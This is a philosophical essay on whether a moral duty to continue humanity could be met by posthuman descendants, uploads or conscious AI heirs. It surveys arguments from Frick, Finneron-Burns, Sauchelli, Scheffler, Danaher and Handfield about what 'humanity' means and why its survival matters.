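# Whether a duty to continue humanity could be met by posthuman or AI successors

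## What a duty to continue humanity is

A duty of continuation is a moral reason or duty for the living to ensure that humanity continues to exist. Philosophers came to the idea late. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) attributes this to the fact that almost nobody in the West before the nineteenth century thought humans could die out. The doctrine of the Great Chain of Being held that God had created a complete series of kinds, none of which could ever disappear, and Christians expected the world to end in eternal life for believers. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s, and Christianity then declined among the educated. A systematic literature on the ethics of human extinction has developed only in the past two decades or so.

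Most of that literature concerns whether extinction would be bad, and why. A further question is what the duty would require us to continue. Suppose human beings died out and were succeeded by descendants so altered that nobody would call them human, or by machines with minds. Suppose too that these successors lived good lives and behaved decently. Whether we would have met the duty depends on why there should be one.

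### Why anyone might have this duty

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be terrible if war or plague caused it. But billions of people will also die, many of them horribly, if humanity survives. As Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and a defender of the duty has to explain why that matters.

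Some philosophers think that humanity's continuation does not matter, or not enough to create a duty. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns concludes from this that if extinction involved no involuntary harm to people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres agrees with these philosophers, with some qualifications, and also sets out the opposing views. Hans Jonas, an opponent, argued that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do, so morality would vanish from the world if they did. He concluded that we must not act in ways that destroy the future possibility of such life. His imperative is non-consequentialist, meaning that he did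 not derive it from the aim of making the total outcome as good as possible.

### More happy lives, or one thing worth keeping

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the fullest modern treatment of the duty's grounds, compares two arguments.

According to the Argument from Additional Lives, the world is better the more happy lives it contains, other things equal, and extinction would prevent an enormous number of them. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would live if the species lasted another ten million years, assuming a constant population and lives of a hundred years. The lives need not be human. Longtermists, who hold that the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now, also count "digital people" living in computer simulations, and Torres reports their estimate of at least 10^58 of them. The lives of worthy successors would therefore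 count, and happier or more numerous successors would make the world better than we would. The argument also gives no weight to how long the species lasts, so many trillions of people living all at once, followed by extinction, would be as good as the same number spread over a million years.

Many people reject the premise that adding happy people makes the world better. They think it makes the world neither better nor worse, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. Jan Narveson, its best-known early defender, thought that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create people because they would be happy.

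Frick defends the thought by comparing it with promising. If I promise to meet you at noon, I have a reason to turn up, but I have no reason to make promises just so that there will be more kept promises in the world. My reason is conditional. If I make a promise, I should keep it, and I comply just as fully by never making one. Frick thinks that our reasons to give people good lives work in the same way. If we bring someone into existence, that person's life should go well. A couple who raise a happy child meet this condition, and so do a couple who have no child. A couple who knowingly create a miserable child fail it, like someone who makes a promise knowing that they will break it. So the comparison also explains why it seems wrong to create wretched lives, although it is not wrong to refrain from creating happy ones.

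Frick discusses a serious difficulty for the intuition, John Broome's "greediness objection". Suppose Bill exists and we could add Ann with a welfare level of 5 or 10. Adding her at 10 is clearly better than adding her at 5, so the two additions cannot both be exactly as good as not adding her. "Neutral" must therefore mean something looser, that a world with Ann and a world without her do not rank precisely against each other. Now compare a world where Ann has 5 and Bill is unaffected with one where Ann has 10 and Bill has lost 1. The second is better, since the same people exist in both and Ann's gain far exceeds Bill's loss. By neutrality, the first is not worse than the original world without Ann, so the second cannot be worse than the original either. Yet the second differs from the original only by a neutral addition and a harm to Bill. Broome calls neutrality greedy because it cancels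 out the harm.

This is a real problem if neutrality is a claim about how good worlds are. The comparison with promises is less vulnerable to this problem, because it concerns what we have reason to do and does not require ranking worlds with different people in them. Either way, someone who accepts neutrality cannot base the duty on additional lives, and may suspect that it has no other basis.

Frick's alternative is the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness. Great works of art, natural wonders and cultures are plausible examples, and Frick thinks that humanity is another. Someone who claimed to value a cathedral for its own sake, but did not care whether it stood or fell, would not really value it. Samuel Scheffler, on whose work Frick draws, describes something close to a conceptual connection between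 valuing a thing and wanting it to last. So if humanity has final value, the fitting response to it includes being disposed to see that it survives. This argument does not depend on adding up future happiness. G. A. Cohen makes a related case for cherishing existing valuable things, and not just the value in them.

### Lenman's rhinoceroses

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that even if humanity is valuable for its own sake, the exact date of our extinction does not matter from an impartial point of view. Lenman compares humanity to white rhinoceroses. It may well be good that white rhinoceroses exist, but it does not follow that doubling the number now alive would be better. A longer future for the species also just means more rhinoceroses, spread over time instead of alive at once. If we do not care about having more of them at once, Lenman sees no reason to care about having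 more of them over time.

Frick replies that the two cases differ because we value a form of life. To value a form of life is to care that it goes on, not to want many instances of it. Cherishing, protecting, respecting and savouring are all ways of responding to final value that don't require wanting more of the thing valued. Someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, but need not want the number of speakers to grow.

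Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds a mistake in this. There is only one humanity, however many planets people live on, so Frick's remark about instances must be about individual humans. But if respecting the value of humans does not commit us to creating more of them, we could respect it perfectly while the last generation died childless. Frick has told her that he does not intend this. She thinks the comparison with monuments is misleading. The Great Sphinx of Giza can survive without anyone making new sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest. Someone who wants a forest to last need not plant other forests, but must keep replacing its trees.

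I think Frick can accept the forest analogy. Valuing the form of life gives us a reason to create enough people to continue it, but no reason to create more. But he has to describe the form of life, because otherwise we can't tell which successors would continue it.

### What Frick leaves open

Frick does not say how strong the reason is, but he thinks something would presumably outweigh or cancel it if future lives were not worth living. It is a reason to want a flourishing humanity to survive, rather than one that merely "grimly soldiers on".

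Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, turns this gap into an objection. Presumably Frick prefers a future in which every life is barely worth living to extinction, and extinction to a future in which every life is barely not worth living. If the first future is changed into the second one life at a time, extinction becomes preferable at some point, and the difficulty is saying where. Suppose there are a million lives, each counting as +1 or −1. With half of each, total welfare is zero, and humanity's final value tips the balance towards survival. If that final value is only 1, turning a single good life into a bad one, a swing of 2, is enough to outweigh it, so humanity's supposedly great worth is almost negligible. If it is 100,000, survival breaks even with extinction at 450,000 good lives to 550,000 bad ones, but Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose 100,000 over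 90,000. He considers the possibility that such futures are only roughly comparable with extinction, as Einstein's genius is with Bach's, but finds the same problem in saying where they stop being roughly comparable and become worse. He concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction come from the welfare of future lives alone.

I doubt that this defeats the argument from final value. Anyone who thinks that great art matters for its own sake, and that people's suffering matters too, faces the same demand for an exchange rate between the two, and few of us stop valuing art for its own sake because we can't supply one. Fanciullo also has to turn Frick's claim about how we should respond to humanity into a quantity that we can add to a sum of welfare, and Frick need not accept that step. The objection does show that the duty has no stated weight, which will matter whenever humans could be continued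 only with some sacrifice, or whenever the available successors would live better than we do.

The duty also cannot be to continue the species forever, since no species lasts forever. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to delay our extinction are partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons may favour survival for a while, but are likely to favour hastening extinction eventually. If he is right, the strength of the duty changes over time.

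Frick's largest omission is a definition of "humanity." Without one, he does not settle whether a posthuman stage, in which our descendants were no longer human in the ordinary sense, would continue humanity or end it. He raises the issue at the end of the article with a scenario of generations that never meet, where the species survives but much of what we mean by humanity does not. His account of what makes humanity special could support either answer. He mentions complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. A machine or a posthuman might have all of these, but we can value a thing for its qualities without regarding anything else that has them as a substitute.

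### Four readings of the duty

The duty might require us to continue any of at least four things. Whether a conscious artificial intelligence (AI) that inherited the world after the last human had died would meet the duty depends on which of them it requires. "Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, that is, having experiences.

- On the species reading, the duty is to continue *Homo sapiens*. A conscious AI heir would leave the duty broken, however admirable it was.
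- On the person reading, the duty is to continue self-aware beings with lives of their own to lead, human or not. The heir would keep the duty going if it was self-aware as well as conscious and had a life of that kind.
- On the rational-agent reading, the duty is to continue beings that can act on reasons, including moral reasons. The heir would qualify if it could do that, and its consciousness would be beside the point.
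- On the lineage reading, the duty is to continue one particular history of people, cultures and relationships. The verdict depends on the heir's place in that history, on whether it grew up among us and took over what we had begun.

The species reading is the easiest to apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological test, on which extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Neither a catastrophe that killed billions nor the loss of the ability to reproduce would count as extinction while anyone was still alive. But a duty based on this test alone would be odd. Finneron-Burns imagines a man and a woman who survive a catastrophe and can just about feed themselves, with no prospect of rebuilding the population. Humans are not yet extinct, but few people would say that the duty was being met. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together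 with reason, culture and flourishing. Under this definition, neither the couple's survival nor a planet of intelligent machines is enough. She includes human bodies because of the kinship we feel with our own kind.

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, is not persuaded by the appeal to kinship, and asks why that feeling should be strong enough to guide choices such as public policy. He starts instead from the metaphysical question of what kind of thing each of us is. If we are human organisms, as animalists believe, then no non-biological AI could be one of us. If we are minds, the answer depends on what minds require. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of, could count a suitably conscious AI as one of us, but those who think that consciousness needs living tissue could not. Sauchelli himself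 doubts that digital consciousness of our kind is possible. He adds that an AI, like some animals, might have moral status, meaning that others can wrong it, without being part of humanity. So even if we must not mistreat an AI, its existence might not continue ours.

Writers on the risk of extinction often define humanity broadly without much argument. Toby Ord includes any new moral agents that we give rise to, which comes close to the rational-agent reading. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not, which combines something like the person reading with a condition about descent. Nick Bostrom's phrase, "Earth-originating intelligent life", requires neither morality nor experience. Torres points out that if a superintelligent machine killed everyone on Earth and took our place, "human extinction" would not have occurred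 under Bostrom's definition, because the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth. It is hard to believe that anyone who felt bound by a duty to continue humanity would think the machine had fulfilled it.

The lineage reading has supporters, though they do not use that name. Scheffler wants the chain of human generations extended indefinitely, in conditions that let people flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we owe it to past people, who made grave sacrifices for those who would come later, to see that those sacrifices were worthwhile. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would leave important human business undone. None of these arguments obviously excludes an AI heir. A machine could finish a scientific theory that humans had started, and it could honour the dead. It is much less clear whether it would be *our* business by then,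 and whether the people who made the sacrifices would have accepted a machine as the beneficiary.

### Replacement and handover

In a replacement, successors exist and humans no longer do. This is easily confused with a handover, in which humans still exist but AI directs the future. A replacement need not involve AI. In remarks on a survey of philosophers, Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres separates terminal extinction, where the population falls to zero forever and leaves no successors, from phyletic extinction, where *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species. In phyletic extinction, our own descendants replace us, and they might govern themselves as fully as we do.

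Recent work on AI tends to group the two futures, handover and replacement, together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having been largely "in the driver's seat" in setting its own goals. In one passage it discusses both people who would let a digital species succeed us and the possible spread of an ideology of giving up goal-setting to AI. Sauchelli quotes a definition by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that counts extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as "not surviving". There are good reasons to fear all of these, but they may differ greatly in whether they violate a duty of continuation. On the species reading, a handover is compatible with the duty as long as people go on having children, but even the gentlest replacement violates it completely. On the rational-agent reading, replacement by morally serious machines could fulfil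 the duty. The readings give less guidance on a handover that leaves people comfortable, numerous and without influence over anything important. Frick's condition that humanity should flourish is directly relevant to that case, but he does not say whether people can flourish when they no longer decide the course of their history.

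## Humans without reason and machines with it

Finneron-Burns describes two imagined futures in which the readings give different answers. In one, which she calls the Stupid Virus, an infection spreads across the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. They still belong to *Homo sapiens* and go on living, but they have no complex language and make no art, music or scientific discoveries. She also suggests a version without a disease, in which we depend so heavily on technology that we lose our intelligence.

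In the other future, all of us upload our minds to machines. Bostrom describes an upload as a mind transferred to a computer that imitates the original brain's processes, and says a successful upload would keep the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Alternatively, AI might become conscious and live in the same way. Whether machines can be conscious is a separate dispute, and Finneron-Burns supposes that they can. No living human remains in this future, but the machines reason, have a culture, make discoveries and feel emotions. They may well live longer than we do, free of disease and bodily pain, with more time for "robot games and leisure".

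On the species reading, humanity survives the virus but dies out in the world of machines. On the rational-agent reading, the reverse is true. Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity has ended in both worlds, and so that its survival requires both human bodies and human capacities.

Her verdict on the virus is the easier one to accept. Many people regret the loss of any species, but most think that our own extinction would be uniquely bad, and she doubts that this is because *Homo sapiens* is inherently better than other animals. She cites people, described by Derek Parfit, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Since they expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries, they should regard the virus as no better than extinction.

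The verdict depends on the damage being permanent. If the infected might recover in a thousand years, even someone who cared only about reason would want their descendants to survive, because reason would be most likely to reappear among them. Human bodies would then matter as a means to reason. The examples that Finneron-Burns borrows from Bostrom rule out recovery: civilisation collapses and never regains its earlier level, or evolution favours people who are very numerous and not very intelligent. The infected themselves would still matter, because they could suffer, and anyone able to help them would have to. But on this view, there would no longer be a special reason to make sure that more generations like them exist.

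### Survivors who are not enough

The couple who outlive a catastrophe with no hope of rebuilding the population come from a case Finneron-Burns calls Last Man Standing. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, would prefer a few happy lives to none. She suspects most of us would see little point in this, and that people who work to prevent extinction would not be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived. The case is a problem for the person and rational-agent readings as well as the species reading. The two survivors are human, self-aware and able to act on reasons, so on all three readings the duty is still being met while they live.

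Finneron-Burns adds that nobody can say how many humans it takes to make up humanity, and treats this as further evidence that defining humanity as all living humans is not much use. This argument is weak. Nobody can say how many trees make a forest either, and her own definition is just as vague, since she does not say how much culture is enough. The couple's lack of prospects seems more important than their number, because two people who could found a new population would be in a very different position.

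In Hell on Earth, Finneron-Burns's third case of survival without humanity, everyone alive leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Nothing in the description rules out these people reasoning, talking or remembering their history, so humanity survives on all four readings. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, and Finneron-Burns uses the case to ask what role flourishing plays in his view. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, so that humanity ends when people stop flourishing. Or it might be what gives humanity its value, so that humanity would continue without it but we would lose our reason to preserve humanity. She argues that, either way, Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in Hell on Earth.

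Her definition makes flourishing part of what humanity is. Suppose the world government falls after a century and life becomes good again. By her definition, humanity went extinct and then came back, though the same families lived through it all. It is much more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible century. Bostrom's vocabulary allows for this, because he counts the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. He can therefore say that a small population living in misery would be such a catastrophe without saying that humanity had gone. We can say the same about Hell on Earth if flourishing is a condition on our reason to continue humanity, and not part of what humanity is.

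Frick's own case is about history. Each generation hatches only after its parents have vanished, knows of nobody before it and starts from scratch. Finneron-Burns thinks these generations lack, among other things, connections to the people who lived before and will live after them, and knowledge of what those people did or will do. This view is close to the lineage reading.

The case is an imperfect test of that reading, however, because these people would lack much of our reason and culture as well as our history. With nobody to teach them, they would have little language and only as much mathematics as they could invent in one lifetime. To remove only the history, we would have to add machines that taught each generation to speak and do science but told it nothing about its predecessors. Something would still be missing, but we could be less confident that humanity had ended.

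The table shows how the five cases bear on the four readings, for someone who shares the reactions that they are meant to produce.

| Case | Who or what survives | Counts against | Counts in favour of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stupid Virus | Humans without reason, art or science | Species reading | Person and rational-agent readings |
| Uploads and conscious AI | Reason, culture and flourishing, without humans | Species reading, if humanity seems to survive; person and rational-agent readings, if it seems to end | The opposite reading or readings in each case |
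| Last Man Standing | A couple with no prospect of rebuilding the population | Species, person and rational-agent readings | Lineage reading, loosely, since the history is about to stop |
| Hell on Earth | Everyone, in misery | All four, unless we add a condition about flourishing | None |
| Generations that never meet | People who know nothing of their predecessors | Species, person and rational-agent readings | Lineage reading |

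### Defining humanity by what it can do

The machine case divides people most, and some philosophers have adopted definitions on which humanity clearly survives it. Bostrom prefers "Earth-originating intelligent life" to *Homo sapiens* because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species captures what we have reason to value. In his view, a change that left our descendants unable to interbreed with people like us need not be a catastrophe, and might be very desirable. He has not always used this broad definition. Torres pointed out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that in 2002 Bostrom also described existential risks as ones that imperil "humankind as a whole".

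In his book *The Precipice*, Ord bases his definition on morality. He focuses on humans because we know of no other beings that respond to moral reasons and can look at the world and decide to do what is best. If we fail, he writes, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. His definition therefore includes any new moral agents that we give rise to. A clever machine with no grasp of right and wrong would meet Bostrom's definition but not Ord's.

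Finneron-Burns objects that Bostrom and Ord seem to be concerned only with what humans have or could do, and not with humans themselves. She adds that we will almost certainly die out eventually, so if the capacities are what matter, perhaps we should spend less effort on delaying our extinction and more on making sure that something else has those capacities before then, for example by building conscious machines. This is a good argument against anyone who cares only about capacities, but Bostrom and Ord might not, because both add a condition about origins.

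A post for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, gives a reason not to count all moral agents as "humanity". Moral agents might arise independently of us, for example if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after we had died out or left, and some may already exist elsewhere in the universe. If "humanity" covered all of these, our extinction would not end humanity as long as any of them existed. Bostrom says that the fate of a species that evolved to take our place would not strictly be part of the future of humanity, although the species would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. The post therefore uses the phrase "humanity or its descendants", and accepts the odd result that the destruction of humanity's potential might turn out not to be so bad if other agents would have used the same resources well.

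The word "descendants" matters in Ord's definition of humanity. Suppose two groups of machines or creatures have exactly the same abilities, but we brought about one and the other arose on its own. Only the group we brought about belongs to humanity on this definition, so abilities alone don't determine membership. A defender of the rational-agent reading can drop the requirement of descent and say that strangers in another galaxy who had never heard of us could meet a duty to continue humanity, but few people would find that plausible. A defender who keeps the requirement accepts part of the lineage reading.

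Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat humanity (*Menschheit*) as an end and never merely as a means. According to Dean's *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, commentators broadly agree that by "humanity" he meant rational nature, not the human species. McCarty's *The Formula of Humanity* (2014) quotes Kant's claim that "the human being and in general every rational being" is an end in itself. Kant attributed a rational nature to God and thought that there could well be rational beings on other planets. Some humans, such as patients in a permanent vegetative state, lack even minimal rationality. So being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for having "humanity" in this sense. Kant also used the word in other senses, and *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations* cites a recent dictionary of his terms that lists the whole human species as one of them.

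Commentators disagree about which part of rational nature counts as humanity. Some identify it with the power to set ends for oneself, perhaps together with the power to organise them consistently. Others identify it with the capacity for morality, which for beings like us includes a feeling of respect for moral law. Dean defends a stricter interpretation that requires an actual commitment to acting morally. An AI that chose its own goals and ignored everyone else's claims might have humanity on the first interpretation but not on the other two.

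A Kantian case for the rational-agent reading would also need to explain why we should create rational beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that humanity is an end mainly in the sense of a limit on what we may do, rather than something to produce, much as wanting to stay alive stops a sensible person from picking fights with mobsters. We also have duties to cultivate our own rational powers and help other people with their projects. These are duties towards rational beings who exist, and Dean adds that they do not oblige us to have as many children as possible.

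Owen Clifton of Queen's University, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025), argues against the view that we should postpone extinction to keep rational activity going. In his view, we have reason to make people rational, but not to create rational people. This applies the intuition of neutrality to reason instead of happiness. Clifton also thinks that anyone who explains the badness of extinction by lost happiness has trouble with dystopias, since a dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia. He argues that the appeal to rational activity faces similar objections in a stronger form. People under a brutal government may have to plan and calculate all day just to stay alive, so a dystopia could contain a great deal of rational activity.

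### Do bodies belong in the definition?

Anyone who claims that humanity ends in the machine world needs a reason to care about human bodies apart from what people do with them. Finneron-Burns thinks one could either show what is valuable about human bodies in themselves or include bodies in the definition of humanity. She takes the second approach but accepts that it also requires explaining why bodies are important. Her appeal to kinship borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies makes no difference to the cosmos, but it may matter to us.

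Even if we have good reason to keep human bodies, it does not follow that we have a duty to keep them. A family may have good reason to keep an old house it loves without the children having a duty to keep it. Whether bodies matter to us also depends on who "we" are. In the upload case, everyone has moved to a machine, and if they did so willingly, their bodies presumably did not matter very much to them. Handfield takes our attachments to be the main source of reasons to prolong the species. If bodies mattered only because of such attachments, a generation that lost the attachment would lose the reason, and it is strange to think that we could escape a duty by ceasing to care.

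Some duties do come from special relationships, such as parents' duties to their own children. But a parent who feels nothing for a child still has those duties, so they come from the relationship and not from the feeling. Finneron-Burns could say the same of kinship between humans. She would then have to say what that relationship consists in and meet Sauchelli's demand for a strong enough reason to let it guide our choices. If it consists in belonging to the same species, we still need to know why that matters. If it consists in shared memories, upbringing and affection, then an upload with your mother's memories and character seems closer kin to you than a human stranger.

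A better argument for including bodies starts from Frick's idea that humanity is a form of life, much of which is bodily. People eat together, have sex, give birth, nurse the sick and grow old, and much of our art and morality is about these things. Finneron-Burns notes that the uploads would feel no physical pain. They could preserve every poem about hunger or childbirth, but in time they might not see why anyone had written them. On this argument, bodies matter because of the life they make possible, whether or not we favor our own kind. But the argument does not support the species reading, since it would apply equally to other creatures with bodies and lives like ours, and the loss would be a matter of degree.

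Finneron-Burns holds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans simply to go extinct. That does not follow, even if bodies do belong in the definition of humanity. A person could agree with her that humanity had ended in the machine world and still much prefer that world to an empty one. The definition determines whether someone has kept a duty to continue humanity, but not how good the resulting world is or whether we should regret it.

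### When an AI might be one of us

Sauchelli assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings, since we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. This creates a problem for people who write about the danger of extinction from AI, because they need a sense of "us" broad enough to include our evolved descendants but narrow enough to exclude the dangerous machines.

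To show why descendants should count, Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage gives our successors new inheritable traits, and that biologists rightly classify them as a new species. They speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. At least some writers on existential risk would deny that we had gone extinct. He therefore tries out a property, H, which a being has if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is another biological organism with the right relation to our species, such as ancestry or a shared culture. Non-biological machines lack H, so a takeover by them would still threaten us.

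Many of those who worry about AI also believe they could survive without a biological body. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, often think they could live on as uploads. Sauchelli argues that they cannot both believe this and define existential risk by H. He also gives a less exotic case, in which the environment deteriorates so suddenly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts, until little more than the nervous system is left. Even animalists who had widened their view to include other species with H would have to call this extinction, because the organisms would not survive. Most people, however, would say we had survived with artificial bodies.

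Those who think that we are minds can avoid that result, but the functionalists among them may have to count some AI systems as members of our kind, perhaps as what Sauchelli calls our "exceptionally gifted brethren". He imagines AI systems that try and fail to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster, or that outlive a pandemic they did not cause. The deaths would be terrible, but on this view it would not be obvious that we had gone extinct, and there would be reason to think the outcome better for humanity than one in which nobody was left.

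The same view adds to the usual list of existential risks. If each of us survives only as long as a chain of memories does, an event that broke everyone's chain at once might end us all, even if every body stayed alive and the people who woke up the next day were as intelligent as before. Defenders of the lineage reading would also have reason to fear this memory version of the Stupid Virus, since nobody would remember the history they want to continue.

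Sauchelli's argument is more convincing for uploads than for AI systems that we build from scratch. If we are minds, and an upload continues a particular person's mind, then that person has survived, and a world of uploads contains the people who used to have bodies. A newly built AI does not continue anyone's mind. It may be the same kind of thing as we are, but so might thinking beings on a distant planet, and their existence would not make our extinction any less complete. If a new AI can be one of us, it must be much as a newborn child is, through its relation to the people who made it and brought it up.

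## A world without births, and artificial children

In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), nobody has recorded a human birth for more than twenty-five years, and humanity will end when the youngest people die. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses this scenario to ask how much of what we do depends on other people coming after us. Everyone alive in it could still reach a normal age, so if the prospect horrifies us, the reason can't be that the people we love would lose years of life.

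Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean only that other people will go on living after we die. His afterlife conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do, see less reason to do it and care less about it. Research on cancer or earthquake safety would suffer most obviously, since most of its benefits lie in the future. Artists and scholars would lose the audience they work for, and people devoted to a tradition or a nation would know that it was about to end. James's characters even lose interest in sex, and the government opens porn shops to revive it. Scheffler is less sure that pleasures of that kind would suffer. He suggests, though, that we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations, in which case a fine meal or a difficult book might not mean the same to the last people. Some things would still matter,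 such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship. A Monopoly player would care about getting hotels as much as before, because hotels matter only within the game.

Scheffler admits that he is speculating about how people would feel, but our reaction to ordinary mortality supports him. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and governments do not treat this as an emergency. The end of births would cause no additional deaths among people now alive, yet we would regard it as a catastrophe. One explanation is self-interest, since the youngest would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler answers by imagining robots programmed to care for them to the end, and finds it incredible that people would then face extinction calmly. Westerink (2020), in *Motivating future-oriented actions*, cites some contrary evidence from research in which people did not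 intuitively regard human extinction as necessarily bad. Scheffler can reply that we take the survival of others so much for granted that we never notice how far we rely on it, but this reply makes his conjecture hard to test.

Scheffler draws several reasons from the scenario for caring that people come after us. Only they can preserve the things we value once we are dead. We also want a "personalized relation to the future". If people who know us, or who at least belong to our community, outlive us, the future is more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. According to a review by Greaves, his later book sorts our reasons into four kinds: interest (our own lives go better if humanity has a future), love (we love humanity), valuation (we want the things we value to last) and reciprocity (we depend on future people as they depend on us). Unlike Frick's appeal to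 humanity's final value, these reasons start from our own attachments.

### Building the next generation

Suppose the last generation could build its successors. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, even if people were still having children. By "artificial offspring" he means constructed beings who perceive the world much as we do and share enough of our values to pursue similar projects, but lack many of our frailties. His model is Lal, the android daughter in an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. He thinks the abilities of artificial offspring should be within the human range or slightly beyond it, because much cleverer beings might not care about our projects.

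Danaher argues that we have a reason to build artificial offspring, though other obligations might outweigh it. He accepts Scheffler's view that our lives are more meaningful if others will live after us, but replaces "human beings" with "human-like beings". He then argues that artificial offspring might give us a better collective afterlife than children can. They could be cleverer, more persistent and less weak-willed, and so more likely to finish what we had started. They would not need air or water, so they could live where humans could not. Nobody would have to be pregnant with them. They would escape genetic disease and hunger, and perhaps pain too, if some internal warning system could replace it. Danaher does not want people to stop having children. His argument is about our lives, and he is explicit that it does not rest on what happens to the offspring themselves.

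In an infertile world, artificial offspring only have to be better than nothing, so Danaher's claim that they would be better than children no longer matters. The remaining question is whether they would count as an afterlife at all. Danaher thinks they would, because the infertility scenario distresses us even on behalf of strangers, which suggests that genetic parenthood is not what we care about. He infers that we care about having successors who think, value and hope roughly as we do. But all the strangers missing from James's world would have been human, so we cannot tell from the scenario whether we miss them for being human or for thinking, valuing and hoping as we do.

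Danaher also adapts another of Scheffler's thought experiments, in which an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your death. In Danaher's version, the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He thinks we would feel much the same despair. Perhaps we would, but people can despair at losing a substitute that was never as good as the original. A more direct test would be to imagine that James's characters could build artificial heirs, and ask whether they would think the catastrophe had been averted or only softened.

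In a note, Scheffler considers a similar case, in which humans are about to disappear and a new species of non-human persons suddenly emerges. He thinks the newcomers might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. He doubts they would seem as good as human successors, partly because he doubts they would give us a personalised relation to the future. This doubt has less force for artificial offspring, because we would have made them, taught them and lived with them. Crocker (2021) questions Scheffler's later statement that we care about the causal chain of generations continuing, and argues that we would and should have Scheffler's reasons for concern even if the causal links were very unfamiliar. Building a child would be an unfamiliar link, but if the child grew up among us and remembered us, those who lived after us would not all be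 strangers.

Danaher's answer about consciousness is less convincing. He says we can never be certain that other people have experiences and can only infer it from how they behave. He concludes that we should worry no more about artificial offspring lacking experiences than about future humans being philosophical zombies, who behave like us but experience nothing. But other people also have brains like our own, and nobody designed them to seem conscious. If engineers built a machine to behave as we do, we would expect it to behave that way whether or not it had any experiences.

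This gap matters on Scheffler's own argument. He imagines a drug that would make us believe, falsely, that people will live after us. We would not think that taking it restored the value of our activities, because we want actual successors, not just a comforting belief in them. If artificial heirs had no experiences, and experience is part of what we want our successors to have, they would comfort the last generation in much the same way as the drug. Similarly, James's characters lavish attention on dolls because there are no babies, but the dolls do not solve their problem.

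### What artificial heirs could carry on

Even conscious heirs would be better at continuing some projects than others. Cancer research loses its point in an infertile world partly because a cure may take longer to find than anyone has left to live. Artificial heirs would have time to find one, but they would not get cancer themselves. A cure found in time for the last human patients would be a great success, but one found later would only add to knowledge of an extinct species. Danaher counts the relief of suffering among the projects that our heirs could continue, and they could certainly help one another or other animals. But he also thinks it an advantage that they would suffer less than we do, which would leave them less suffering to relieve.

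Artificial children would have far less trouble carrying on mathematics. A mathematician who died with a conjecture unproved could leave it to them as she might leave it to her students, and it would make no difference what their bodies were made of. If she cared about understanding as well as results, she would need heirs who understood the proofs and had some sense of which questions were worth asking.

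It would also matter that they had learned the subject from us, as Handfield explains with a simple model of what each generation gains from its successors. The well-being of generation *i*, if there are *n* generations in all, is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *p* stands for the private goods that a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for the shared goods that it gains when later generations take part in its projects. A longer history can therefore benefit people who are already alive, by increasing *s*. In a note, Handfield adds that our lives would go no better if unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to produce the achievements we hope for. Those who produce them must be culturally continuous with us, but they need not belong to our species. Handfield assumes that no other species will be, so he does not discuss artificial heirs, but his model could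 include them. Heirs who had started from the mathematician's notes would add to her shared goods. Shared goods can also be negative. Handfield thinks that our own lives might be worse if our successors committed terrible injustices, or destroyed great works of art and replaced them with kitsch. The last generation might then be better off without heirs if its heirs would do such things.

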